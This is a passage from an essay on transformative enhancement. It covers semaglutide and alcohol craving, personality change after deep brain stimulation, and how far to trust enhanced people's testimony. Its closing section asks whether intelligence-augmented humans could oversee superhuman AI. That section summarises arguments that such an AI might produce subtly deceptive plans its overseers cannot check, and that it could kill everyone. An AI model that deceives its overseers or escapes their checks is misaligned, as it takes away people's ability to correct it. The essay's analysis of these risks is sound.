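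*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 48 adults who had a drinking problem but were not seeking treatment for it. The study excluded anyone already trying to cut down. Half the participants received weekly injections of semaglutide for nine weeks, and the other half received a placebo. The semaglutide group's craving fell more, and they drank less on the days when they drank, though they did not drink on fewer days. They also drank less in a laboratory session where people could have their favorite drink at their own pace for two hours, but only 25 people had data for that comparison.

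This is close to the experiment we want, because the drug reduced a desire that the participants had not been trying to reduce. But the researchers measured drinking, craving, side effects and mood, not whether people were glad to crave less. The participants had also volunteered for a trial of a drug that might affect their drinking, so they were probably not very attached to drinking.

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 108 people with obesity had sought help for their drinking before they were treated. All were offered therapy, and half also received semaglutide for 26 weeks. The share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26 with placebo. Craving scores fell by 9.2 and 6.1 points, respectively, on a 30-point scale. Five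 people in the placebo group left the trial after getting a prescription for semaglutide. They evidently wanted the drug before the trial had given them any, although some may have wanted it for their weight.

These patients had the same standard before the drug could have influenced them, so if they approve of craving less, their approval is not suspect in the way Ana's would be. The same is true of the 50 patients in a trial of semaglutide tablets at the University of Colorado. Kelley (2026), in *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*, reports that they too were seeking treatment and that the tablets lowered their daily cravings over eight weeks.

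It is uncertain how directly the drug acts on desire. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that the Colorado tablets did not significantly reduce craving when researchers deliberately provoked it in the laboratory. They add that nausea could make people drink less without changing whatever keeps them drinking. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group. None of the trials has shown whether the benefits last after people stop taking the drug.

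Outside the trials, many people who take these drugs seem to lose some interest in alcohol without having asked to. Gray (2026), in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*, reports on a survey of 2,009 American adults, including 242 who drank alcohol when they began taking a GLP-1 drug. Of these 242, 44% said they drank less during the first three months, and 3% said they drank more. Only about a tenth of everyone surveyed had heard that the drugs might reduce the urge to drink. The answers depend on memory, but they suggest that most of those who drank less had not approved of the change beforehand, because they did not know it could happen.

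#### Relief and regret about food

*Beyond the prescription* reports that people who take these drugs welcome the silencing of "food noise", their name for persistent thoughts about eating. *Semaglutide treatment in hypothalamic obesity* describes interviews with people whose obesity comes from damage to a part of the brain that regulates hunger. After two years on semaglutide, one said, "I was never full before, but now I am."

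These people had presumably wished for years to be less hungry, so the drug seems to have made their appetites fit values they already held. But *Beyond the prescription* argues that prejudice against fat people leads them to see ordinary hunger as a problem. If so, people's approval of a change before it happens can also come from a questionable source.

Other patients regretted what they had lost. In *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, one person complained that toast now "tasted like cardboard", and another liked food less than before. Nausea was more common among people with such complaints, and some people without nausea enjoyed food more because they ate more slowly. *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* warns that researchers may record the same complaint as either an abnormal taste or reduced pleasure, depending on how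 they ask.

The complaints show that people can lose a liking and still think it was worth having. If people endorsed only what they currently liked, a person who stopped enjoying toast would not mind. These patients had kept their old standards, as had the blind people who were disappointed by Bach-y-Rita's device.

### Whether stimulation changes personality

Some people also object to what brain stimulation has done to them. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports interviews in which a few patients and relatives described new impulsiveness, irritability, selfishness or excessive euphoria. One patient remembered that after the operation he or she was irritable and belligerent and drove everyone in the hospital crazy. A relative described a man who had become so sensitive that he cried at films. Some of these changes faded within months, but others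 lasted.

Ethicists have often treated stories like these as evidence that stimulation changes personality. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argue that such claims rest on a small number of cases and go far beyond what researchers have measured in patients. In a 2019 reply, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, clinicians emphasize that Parkinson's disease and its drugs can themselves alter mood, personality and thinking. A man who is more impulsive three years after surgery has also had the disease for three more years, so his family can't tell from the timing alone whether the electrode is responsible.

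Attempts to measure personality change after deep brain stimulation have been inconclusive. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the instruments researchers use, describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. The same researchers found no change in a second study that used a different questionnaire. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that in most studies fewer patients had impulse-control disorders after surgery than before. This may be partly because surgery allows patients to take less dopamine medication.

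With OCD, it is also unclear which state to compare the patient with. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* agrees that much of the debate is speculative, and suggests that a change in the person may be part of recovering. *Becoming more oneself?*, based on the experiences of 18 OCD patients, raises similar doubts about how to define a change of personality. Mr. B. had been ill since he was about 13, so if he now felt more like himself, he could not have been comparing himself with an earlier, healthy adult self.

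Gilbert and colleagues are right that a handful of cases cannot show how common such changes are. Doctors write up the man who comes to love Johnny Cash, but not the hundreds of patients whose tastes stay the same. There is still evidence that drives can change. The criticism does not apply to the studies of dopamine agonists, which compare hundreds or thousands of patients, and it is hard to explain why Mr. B.'s taste in music changed with the state of his stimulator's battery unless the stimulation affected it.

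Few patients seem to consider before surgery that it might change their personality. In *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease*, about a tenth of patients said they had feared such a change, and the fear often faded after they talked to a doctor. Patients who accepted the risk would not necessarily have approved of any particular new desire.

### How often approval follows the drive

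Nobody yet knows how often a new drive wins approval regardless of its worth, because these studies counted symptoms, drinks and cravings and did not measure endorsement separately. People do not always approve of what they have come to want or like. Some gamblers try to stop, and some people on semaglutide miss enjoying their food. Approval seems most likely when the treatment also lifts the person's mood or impairs her insight, as it did for the manic patient, and less likely when it changes one narrow pleasure and leaves the rest of her outlook alone. But this pattern comes from a few cases and some interviews, and a proper study could overturn it.

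Before treatment, researchers in such a study would ask patients which new or stronger desires they would welcome and which they would dread. Afterwards, they could measure wanting by how much effort or money patients would spend on something, and liking by how much they enjoyed it at the time. To measure endorsement, they could ask whether patients would keep the desire if they could lose it and still have the benefits of treatment. They would ask this once with the stimulation on and once with it off, in random order, without telling patients which was which. Many patients would guess from their symptoms, so the researchers should also ask their families.

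It would help to start with drives whose worth outsiders can judge. Suppose 100 patients acquire an urge to gamble that is ruining them, and another 100 acquire an urge to exercise that is doing them good. With the stimulation on, 90 of the exercisers endorse their new desire, and so do 60 of the gamblers. If we again start from a 50% chance that a patient's new drive is good, her endorsement should raise it to

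0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If only 10 of the gamblers endorsed their urge, the figure would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, and a patient's approval would be fairly good evidence. Comparing approval with the stimulation on and off would help explain the result. If 60 gamblers approved with it on and 20 with it off, the current would account for much of the approval.

Ana's friend could use these numbers only if approval worked the same way for magnetic patterns as for gambling and exercise. The researchers could not check this without first knowing which magnetic patterns were worth caring about.

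## What enhanced people could show to the unenhanced

Even if the clinic sold compass implants to anyone who wanted one, most people would probably go without for years because of the price, the surgery or a lack of interest. They would still hear a lot from people who had the implant and would have to decide how much of it to believe.

### Proving a sense but not a value

Imagine a few sighted people in a community where everyone else is blind. Their talk of color makes no sense to their neighbors, but they can say that there is a wall thirty paces ahead, and anyone can confirm it by walking forward with a hand out. After enough successful predictions, the blind people would reasonably conclude that the sighted people perceive a part of reality that blind people cannot. *The Argument from Religious Experience*, by the philosopher C. D. Broad (1930), uses a similar case to ask whether mystics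 might perceive something other people cannot.

Ana could prove her magnetic sense in the same way. While she is out of the room, her friend tosses a coin to decide which of two boards to hide a live cable behind. She comes in and points to a board, and they repeat this ten times. If she were guessing, her chance of being right every time would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

If she is right ten times, and he has made sure she can't hear the cable hum, he can be confident that she senses it, even if he doesn't know what the sensation is like.

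A sighted person has no comparable way to prove to her blind neighbors that a sunset is worth seeing. She can predict when the air will cool and when her sighted friends will stop talking and look west, but these predictions could come true even if sunsets were dull and her friends easily pleased. The wall test works because her neighbors can touch the wall she sees, but they have no other way to perceive the beauty of a sunset.

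Ana could show that her love of the tram depot responds to something real. Suppose ten people with compass implants visited twenty sites separately and ranked them by beauty. If their rankings matched, they would probably be responding to features of the magnetic fields rather than making it up. But agreement alone would not show that they were right. Broad pointed out that drunks agree in seeing snakes or rats, yet nobody takes this as evidence of rats, partly because the cat doesn't react and the cheese hasn't been nibbled. Ana's friend has no comparable evidence to check for magnetic beauty.

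The recipients might also agree because they had learned what to admire. Broad noted that Catholic mystics may have visions of the Virgin Mary, while Protestant mystics almost certainly will not. Believers then treat such visions as evidence for what their religion had already taught them. A clinic could produce similar agreement by giving every patient a guide to the city's loveliest fields.

Broad did think mystics had a partial answer. The founders of religions taught ideals, such as loving one's neighbor, that other people later recognized as good. He took this as some reason to listen to their claims about things nobody else could verify, though he was unsure how strong a reason it was. Ana could build a similar record. Suppose that after a large increase in intelligence she pointed out that the region's electricity prices were unfair to people who work at night, and the residents agreed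 as soon as she explained why. After a dozen such cases, they would have some reason to take her seriously when she praised something they could not understand.

Such a record would be less useful if she had the pleasure implant, because the implant might distort her judgment about magnetic patterns but not about prices.

### A memory implant that people could not picture

The person listening to Ana might try to imagine her life instead of relying on her word. Tubig and Klein found that people have trouble doing this even when the enhancement sounds modest. They are interviewing people at risk of dementia because of their family history or genetic test results. Each has a parent, sibling or child with dementia, so many know well what it is like to live with someone whose thinking is failing. They chose this group because earlier research on attitudes to enhancement had mostly overlooked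 it.

The participants watch short videos about imaginary brain implants. One, a "memory device", improves short-term memory by sending small amounts of electricity through electrodes. The narrator explains that users might remember a long grocery list without writing it down, or keep track of their appointments without a calendar. Participants are asked to imagine having a better short-term memory than ever before, and perhaps better than anybody they know. The interviewers then ask participants what they think of the device and whether it would improve their lives.

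Interviewees could usually discuss the ethics of enhancement in general. Some asked practical questions, such as whether each day's memories would replace those of the day before. Others compared the implants to pacemakers, hearing aids or the glasses in science-fiction films that identify whoever is approaching. But they often hesitated when interviewers asked how they would experience an enhancement themselves. One participant would have been delighted to regain the abilities of a 20-year-old, but said of going beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like." Another said it was "totally hard to imagine".

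Tubig and Klein consider two explanations. The videos may have given people too little information, in which case a fuller account of the device or better examples from daily life might help. Or enhancement may be a transformative experience, in which case no amount of information would be enough. They think we should take the second possibility seriously. They mention a woman known as AJ, who could remember her past in extraordinary detail. She called her memory a burden and compared it to "a running movie that never stops". While talking to someone, she would be thinking about the Friday in December 1982 when she started a job at a store.

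AJ's account supports the first explanation too. Someone who thinks of a better memory as forgetting fewer groceries can quickly learn from her that it might also be exhausting. The researchers could show participants her testimony and see whether they still found enhancement hard to imagine. If they did, the case that enhancement is a transformative experience would be stronger. The findings are preliminary. Tubig and Klein do not give the number of interviews, and some of their quotations come from an earlier study of devices intended for treatment.

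Tubig and Klein do not conclude that testimony is useless. A woman whose father calls a ball a "circle", or stops mid-story because he can't find a simple word, sees how much his confidence depends on language. So she may have a better idea than most people of what an implant that helped with words would be worth. Even if dementia is itself transformative, she understands it better than a stranger does.

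This is encouraging for Ana's friend. If he spent a year around her, he would find out whether she avoided certain streets or slept badly near a refrigerator, and what she talked about when she came home from the depot. But people who have watched a relative lose abilities know mainly the harm of falling below the normal range. AJ's experience suggests that rising above it may not be equally valuable.

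### Bloom's case for asking other people

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks we rely too much on imagination. His *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019) defends testimony through a conversation between the narrator and a vampire. She offers to convert him and says that none of the hundreds of vampires she has talked to has any regrets. He replies with L. A. Paul's objections to relying on what vampires say.

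The vampire answers that people constantly rely on other people's experience. A woman with a severe infection takes antibiotics, although researchers never tested them on her. If hundreds of reviewers call a beach resort the worst experience of their lives, she books another one. People are also often bad at predicting what will make them happy. In one example, a man always orders steak at his favorite restaurant, never enjoys it, and ends up eating half of his wife's salmon. One night he takes her advice, orders the salmon and loves it. The vampire concludes that people should give *more* weight to others' reports when an experience is transformative, because their own imagination is least useful then.

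The narrator raises Paul's objection that such choices are inauthentic, and the vampire replies that the man in the restaurant is still choosing, only with better evidence. This seems right about the man's dinner and about whether Ana would enjoy the compass implant.

But the vampire disdainfully accepts one of the narrator's objections. The narrator would not mind coming to like spinach or jazz, but he objects to coming to approve of drinking people's blood, because he believes it is wrong and does not want to lose that belief. Contented vampires can tell him whether he would be happy, but their contentment does not show that drinking people's blood is all right.

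### Whether other people's reports apply

The vampire also advises the narrator to look for data on people like him when he thinks about having children. Bloom's review of research on parenthood shows why the similarity matters. In a comparison of 22 countries, parents in Norway and Hungary were happier than childless couples, while those in Australia and Britain were less happy. The deficit was largest in the United States, and policies such as paid parental leave helped explain the differences between countries. The answer also depends on what researchers ask, since people who spent more time caring for children reported more meaningful lives but not happier ones.

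Ana therefore faces the problem in Sarah Moss's epidural example. An overall figure may not apply to her, because the groups she belongs to, called *reference classes*, may have different statistics. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) describes Moss's view that when the stakes are high, a probability can be a reason to act only if it amounts to knowledge. Ana's probability would not amount to knowledge unless she could rule out being an exception.

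People who volunteer early for brain surgery are likely to be unusual. Suppose again that 70% of those who received the compass implant are pleased with it, which made it worth 4 to Ana, compared with 2 for staying as she is. But suppose also that three quarters of the volunteers love novelty and the rest are cautious. Of the novelty lovers, 80% are pleased, compared with 40% of the cautious ones. These figures produce the same overall rate, since (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.7. If Ana is cautious, and still values being pleased at 10 and being displeased at −10, her own calculation should be

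(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −10) = −2.

This is worse than staying as she is, so the good bet has become a bad one, even though the clinic's 70% was accurate.

Pettigrew agrees that Ana should not simply apply the overall figure to herself, but he thinks Moss asks too much. By her standard, hardly anyone facing an important decision could know even that there was at least a 50% chance of rain in the next ten minutes, because few people know everything that affects the weather. He thinks Ana should include her uncertainty in the calculation. If she thinks the 70% figure and the 40% figure are equally likely to apply to her, her chance of being pleased is 55%. The implant is then worth 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, and she should decline. She should accept only if she is more than two-thirds confident that the 70% figure applies.

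The clinic could give her better evidence by borrowing a method from the economist Steven Levitt, whose experiment Bloom describes. People undecided about a major change, such as leaving a job or a partner, tossed a virtual coin on a website. Those whose coin favored the change were more likely to make it, and they later reported being happier than the others. Chance determined the groups, so the difference was unlikely to come from one group having bolder people.

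The clinic could offer the compass implant by lottery to people who were undecided about it. While Ana hesitates, their experience would be a better guide for her than that of people who had rushed to sign up. It would be less useful to somebody who had never considered having an implant. A lottery also wouldn't solve the contamination problem. With the pleasure implant, it might show only that the device could make undecided people approve of it too.

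### Outsiders who misjudge and insiders who adapt

Disabled people already have to describe their lives to a majority who may find those lives hard to imagine. Tubig and Klein cite philosophers of disability who argue that nondisabled people exaggerate how bad it is to be disabled, because their bodies and experience limit what they can imagine. When a hearing person imagines being deaf, for example, she may think of losing music and the voices of her friends. Someone who has been deaf from birth has not lost these things, and may have many good conversations in sign language.

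Enhanced people can also misunderstand the unenhanced. When the man who was born deaf considers a cochlear implant, his hearing doctor may underestimate what he would give up, while his Deaf friends may underestimate what he would gain. He could ask people who went deaf as adults and then received implants, since they know both conditions. But they may be the wrong comparison for him, because they wanted to recover something they missed and he does not miss it.

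Sometimes a clear account fails because of the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions families who do not believe a depressed relative's account of depression. It also reports the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's point that our culture has a role for a disabled person as a "brave inspiration", but not as someone thriving in an unusual body. When a disabled woman says her life is going well, people may admire her courage instead of believing her. Similarly, if Ana's neighbors can imagine only addicts and visionaries spending every evening at a tram depot, they may decide which she is and stop listening.

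People adapt to the conditions they live with, which can make their testimony harder to interpret. Bloom's vampire observes that people who live in a small, smelly apartment soon stop being bothered by it. They have not improved the apartment, whereas a deaf woman who learns to sign and makes friends in the Deaf community has made her life better. Both might report more satisfaction than an outsider would expect. Dismissing the deaf woman's report as mere adaptation would be a mistake, especially since hearing people have adapted to their own lives too. An outsider can learn more by asking what she does in a typical week and what frustrates her than by asking for a single rating.

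Being glad of a choice is also different from advising someone else to make it. Bloom retells a case from the philosopher Kieran Setiya in which a couple could have avoided having a child with chronic joint pain by waiting a week to conceive, but didn't. They love their son and are thrilled to have him, but they admit that, on average, it is better to have a child without the condition. Ana might similarly be glad to have her implant, because it has become part of a life she loves, and still advise a friend not to get one, so he should ask her both whether she is glad and what she would advise.

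Her answers may also depend on how other people have arranged the world. Most societies are designed for people who can see and hear, which adds to the difficulty of being blind or deaf. If magnetic senses became common, architects might stop putting up exit signs because most people could feel where the doors were. Enhanced people could then truthfully say that life without the sense was hard, but part of the hardship would come from the missing signs.

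### What would make trust reasonable

Ana's friend can check some of her claims directly, but for others he can check only whether she is a credible witness.

| Ana's claim | What her friend could check |
|---|---|
| There is a live cable behind this wall. | Whether there is one |
| I am happier with the implant. | Her sleep, her moods, her friendships and whether she keeps the implant |
| You would be glad to have it. | How satisfied similar people are, preferably people chosen by lot |
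| The field at the depot is beautiful. | Whether other recipients agree without consulting one another |
| These patterns are worth preserving for their own sake. | Her reliability on other questions of value, and how she came to care about the patterns |

He can judge her happiness partly from her behavior, much as Dougherty and colleagues judge the happiness of a dog on a beach. But he would have to take the last two claims on trust, because nothing he can observe would settle them.

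In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked which experts a layperson should trust. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* summarizes his advice as to examine the experts' arguments, see whether other experts agree, look for independent evidence of their expertise, ask whether they have a personal stake in the claim, and consider their track record. Ana could do fairly well by these criteria with a compass implant, because she has a record of finding cables and nobody designed the implant to make her like what she finds. She would have an obvious bias with the pleasure implant.

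Agreement is more convincing when people reach it by different routes. In the earlier calculation, one approving compass recipient raised the friend's estimate that the patterns were worth caring about from 50% to 75%. A second, whose approval did not depend on the first's or on some shared influence, would raise it to

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 90%.

If the two had learned to love the patterns from the same teacher, the second person's testimony would add much less. The most useful witnesses for Ana's friend would therefore be people with different devices and teachers, including some who still thought the patterns worth preserving after having their implants removed.

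How much trust he needs also depends on what she asks of him. He could reasonably sign a petition to delay the depot's demolition for a year on her word and that of a few others. He would need much better evidence before he gave up his savings to buy the depot. Before the residents let her judgment guide an AI system, they would also need ways to hold her accountable.

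## Whether augmented humans could oversee AI

An ordinary engineer can check the routes that Ana's AI system plans for power lines. If the system reasoned far better than any human, an overseer might be unable to tell a good plan from a subtly mistaken or deceptive one. Some people who worry about such systems therefore want to make the overseers more intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are prominent advocates of this idea. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. An entry in the book's online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, explains why smarter humans might find a safe method.

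Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers are nowhere near a solution and would not reliably recognize one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept fooling themselves about turning lead into gold. Many researchers hope that AI will solve the problem for them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best humans can't would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe. A person somewhat more intelligent than Einstein might do better by catching herself rationalizing and learning to expect success only when she was going to succeed.

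Yudkowsky and Soares also think such people would be much easier to trust than an AI, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. The smartest people alive share the basic social motives of the rest of us. Those people are within the normal human range, so their example supports modest enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, better than radical enhancement. They want enhancement to happen slowly, and they want the people who receive it to be visibly altruistic from the start and to work in well-designed institutions with good incentives. Even then, they accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

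Their last condition is that AI companies stop first. Augmented researchers might need decades to solve alignment, which would be too late if an AI breakthrough came in 2028 or 2032.

### Ways to make people more intelligent

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, surveyed possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants many people to be seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, which is about 205 on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points. He estimates that only one person in a trillion would naturally reach this level, so probably nobody ever has.

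| Method | What it would involve | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Scanning a brain, simulating it on a computer and improving the simulation | Scientists know little about the slower processes in neurons |
| Gene editing in adults | Adding genetic variants linked to intelligence to brain cells | Editing can damage DNA, and the gain would be at most 30 to 45 IQ points |
| Germline engineering | Growing a baby from a cell with many such variants | Scientists cannot yet reliably prepare the cell for healthy development, and the baby has to grow up |
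| Signaling molecules | Reactivating, for example, a child's ability to learn | Side effects are unknown, and some lost connections may never return |
| Electrodes | Linking distant brain areas, or two people's brains | Linking areas within a brain might take over a million connections, and electrodes kill neurons |
| Neuron transplants | Adding more than 100 million neurons from a laboratory | The surgery is risky, and the new cells may not integrate |

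Benson-Tilsen expects germline engineering to work. It relies on polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The scores he cites explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. He rounds this down to a third. If scientists could produce an embryo whose score was 10 standard deviations above average, its expected gain in IQ would be

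10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

This is less than half of his target. It also assumes that a relationship measured in ordinary people would hold for genomes nobody has ever had.

He thinks brain emulation carries the greatest danger of value drift, an unchosen change in values. Structures deep in the brain have an especially strong influence on what people value. Their physiology varies more than that of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so simulating them accurately would take more work. Where engineers didn't know the details, they would fill them in with whatever made the simulation work, and they might end up with a brilliant reasoner who cared about the wrong things. The other methods instead modify a working human brain.

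Yudkowsky and Soares's assurance about shared emotions thus fits a genetically enhanced person much better than an emulated one. But the genetic method makes another of their conditions harder to meet, because an institution can choose adults with a long record of altruism, but nobody can know what kind of adult an embryo will become.

### How far augmentation lags behind AI

In late 2026, no available treatment can give a healthy person anything like 50 extra IQ points. Companies already screen embryos to help parents reduce their future children's risk of disease, but choosing among a few embryos is far weaker than assembling a new genome. In his survey, Benson-Tilsen dismisses brain training and drugs for healthy people as too weak for his purpose. When he wrote it, brain implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections. The devices that already change people's senses and drives, such as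 the feelSpace belt and the electrodes for Parkinson's disease, were not designed to make people reason better.

AI companies release more capable systems every few months, while each generation of genetically enhanced people would take about two decades to grow up. In a discussion below Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one commenter expected AI with general human-level ability in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years later, between 2032 and 2056. The commenter guessed that large gains in human intelligence would take about 50 years, because scientists would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before trying more.

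A more optimistic reply suggested that researchers might develop the genetic methods in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion. If the children began research at 20, they would do so between 2051 and 2056, about when superintelligence arrives in the commenter's slowest case. Implants or signaling molecules for adults could in theory be much faster, but nobody has shown that they would work.

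A halt to AI development would allow time to develop augmentation, and it would matter even if augmentation came early. Suppose researchers need 30 years to solve alignment but only 20 to build superintelligence. If augmentation doubles the speed of both, they build superintelligence in 10 years, still five years before they know how to align it. If governments halt work on superintelligence, augmentation shortens the wait for a solution from 30 years to 15.

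### Whether greater intelligence would change a person's values

These proposals would not add a new sense or a new drive. Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that depend on thinking, including those that require creativity or good judgment. In practice he means IQ, because it is easy to measure. He leaves out kindness, emotional temperament and conscientiousness.

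Suppose the clinic offers Ana a treatment that makes her much more intelligent and does nothing else. The residents could accept her as overseer without deciding whether magnetic patterns are worth caring about. She would be better at securing the electricity supply they already want, and they would not have the reason to doubt her approval of a route that the pleasure implant would give them. For the same reason, people would need to place far less trust in an augmented alignment researcher than in someone with a new drive, provided that the increase in intelligence did not itself change her values.

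In 2022, Benson-Tilsen posed a dilemma that casts doubt on this:

1. A mind can become much more capable only by gaining a great deal of new understanding.
2. If the new understanding becomes fully part of the mind, it changes the concepts in which the mind thinks about what it values, and so shifts its values.
3. If the new understanding stays mostly separate, something other than the old mind has to develop and apply it, and the two may want different things.
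4. So the mind must accept either a large shift in its values or a lot of conflict.

To see how step 2 might work, suppose Ana has always wanted a safe power grid, by which she meant one with few accidents. After the treatment, she works out that one design would cause a small fire every year, while another would run perfectly for a century and then cause a disaster. Both designs have the same expected number of deaths. Her old idea of safety doesn't tell her which is better, so she has to extend it. Someone else who started with the same idea might extend it differently.

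This changes what she would approve, but engineers go through similar changes during training and still care about keeping people safe. The argument shows that new understanding can leave a person with choices her old values do not settle, not that she would come to want something alien. The risk is that she would make hundreds of such choices, each for reasons the residents could not follow, and end up with an idea of safety they would reject.

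Benson-Tilsen himself was unsure that changing a mind's concepts must change its values. He considered a rule under which a mind acts on new understanding only when it can describe the consequences unambiguously in its old terms. Ana could follow this rule by recommending only routes whose drawbacks and dangers she can describe in words the residents already use. The rule would protect the residents but exclude some good routes. It might be less useful for alignment itself if the solution depends on ideas with no equivalent in anyone's present thinking.

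Step 3 applies if Ana leaves the new understanding in a computer program or with a team of specialists. She would then rely on answers she could not fully check. She could test some of them, just as someone who doubts Kirchhoff's laws, the basic rules of electric circuits, can measure a few circuits. But checking every answer would take too long, and spot checks might miss a bias. People who rely on a very capable AI are in the same position, as are the residents who rely on Ana. Relying on others often causes no serious conflict. A calculator has no goals of its own, and most patients do well to trust their doctors. Conflict is more likely when the separate part has its own goals and does most of the thinking.

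The dilemma is also less severe when a mind gains understanding slowly enough to absorb it, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's condition about pace. *Weak transhumanism* proposes spreading the increase over generations, with some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, so that no one would move far from her starting point.

#### Noticing and correcting drift

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that greater intelligence could make values more stable. People can observe their own minds and guide how those minds change, and someone who understood neuroscience and psychology much better could do so more skillfully. The post proposes a brain-computer interface that repeatedly converts its signals back into ordinary brain activity, so the user can still follow her own thoughts. It leaves open what algorithm would do this.

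Two of the post's examples suggest that self-knowledge may not be enough. People with depression often want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but cannot make themselves do so. A woman with chronic pain discovered that an electrode in her brain produced erotic pleasure, and stimulated herself so often that she neglected her obligations. Both kinds of patient might understand what was happening and still be unable to stop it, while the manic Dutch patient could not see that anything was wrong.

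Experiments could show how often intelligence alone changes values, but there is little direct evidence. *How does enhancing cognition affect human values?* (2015) observes that the debate has concentrated on a few values, such as safety and authenticity. It asks whether wider effects depend more on the technology or on the mental ability it targets. To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers would have to improve people's reasoning without changing their moods or drives, then track their values for years. Stimulants would be a poor test because they also affect motivation. No treatment yet produces a large increase in intelligence, so researchers can't test the effect of one.

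### How amplification could backfire

Benson-Tilsen supports amplification, but in his 2026 essay he listed every reason he could think of why it might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him pause. He assumes anyone could have the treatment, because he thinks reserving it for good people would be impractical and ethically fraught. An institution could still choose altruists for its own staff, but it could not stop others from becoming smarter too.

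Many augmented humans might work on making AI more powerful, which pays well and appeals to people who like technical puzzles. Some of that research needs only ideas and ordinary computers, so it would be hard to regulate. Benson-Tilsen fears that extra intelligence would help alignment research less. Researchers building more capable systems can quickly see what works, but he thinks most of the key alignment problems appear only in systems too dangerous to test. Extra intelligence may not do much to speed up persuading politicians either, because that depends more on patient explanation than on brilliant ideas.

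He also worries that society could lose control of people so unlike anyone it has dealt with. Parents and teachers might not know how to pass on their values to them, and officials might not be able to tell when they were lying or mistaken. The first users might be unusually reckless, since cautious people would wait. If others persecuted them, they might become hostile. If they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistake and persuade everyone else to go along with it.

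This gives Benson-Tilsen an answer to the reversal test, which he had used in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) to argue that the present level of human intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one. But the present level may be safest for now simply because laws and customs have adapted to it, and a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

#### Testing an overseer nobody can match

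The residents could test Ana's judgment on problems whose answers they would eventually learn. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that augmented researchers would succeed whenever they expected to, and a long record of predictions would show whether this was true. Suppose she declares 50 designs safe, and all 50 turn out to be. Someone who was wrong 5% of the time would have the same perfect record with a probability of

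0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

Someone who was wrong 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of being right 300 times in a row. That error rate would be excellent in most jobs, but frightening in someone deciding whether to turn on a machine that could kill everyone. The test problems might also be easier than the real decision. Being right 300 times in a row would therefore show that Ana was much better than other overseers, but not that she was good enough to make that decision.

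Her character would need a different test. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others, and interviewing their friends and relatives. It also recommends enhancing a group, so that its members can notice if one of them starts to change strangely. A commenter on the post would look for people who have made great sacrifices to keep promises, without expecting a reward. The commenter fears that a kind person who became vastly more capable might come to care more about new beings she could create than about existing people. The post's author replies that killing people to make room for others would hardly be kind.

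For an overseer, the commenter's test seems better. The residents need Ana to keep serving *them* even if she discovers a grander project, and a general wish to do good would not guarantee that. Her record of keeping promises is still imperfect evidence, because she kept them before she had the power to break them without consequences.

#### Capability without wisdom

Benson-Tilsen also lists the possibility that IQ might rise without wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength. The child would be fairly safe if it also had an adult's self-control, but could do terrible harm without it.

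One commenter on the essay called this the strongest argument against amplification. Researchers have tests for IQ but none for wisdom, so they know more about how to increase IQ. Another commenter estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and argued that almost none of them are working on the danger from AI. Someone replied that the usual scale comes from rich, healthy countries. If the global average is 90 rather than 100, the number falls to about one million, still far more than the number of people working on the problem.

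This suggests that intelligence alone does not lead people to see the danger or act on it. But the comparison is between people born with different abilities, and most of those million have jobs and obligations that leave little time for AI research. They might also disagree about the danger, or think someone else should deal with it. So the comparison is weak evidence about what people would do if they became much more intelligent.

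In the first of his two essays, Benson-Tilsen replied that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so greater intelligence should help with them. He thinks smarter AI developers would grasp the danger more vividly, much as someone who understands viruses recoils from a needle that has just been in an infected person's arm. He concedes that very smart people can also deceive themselves.

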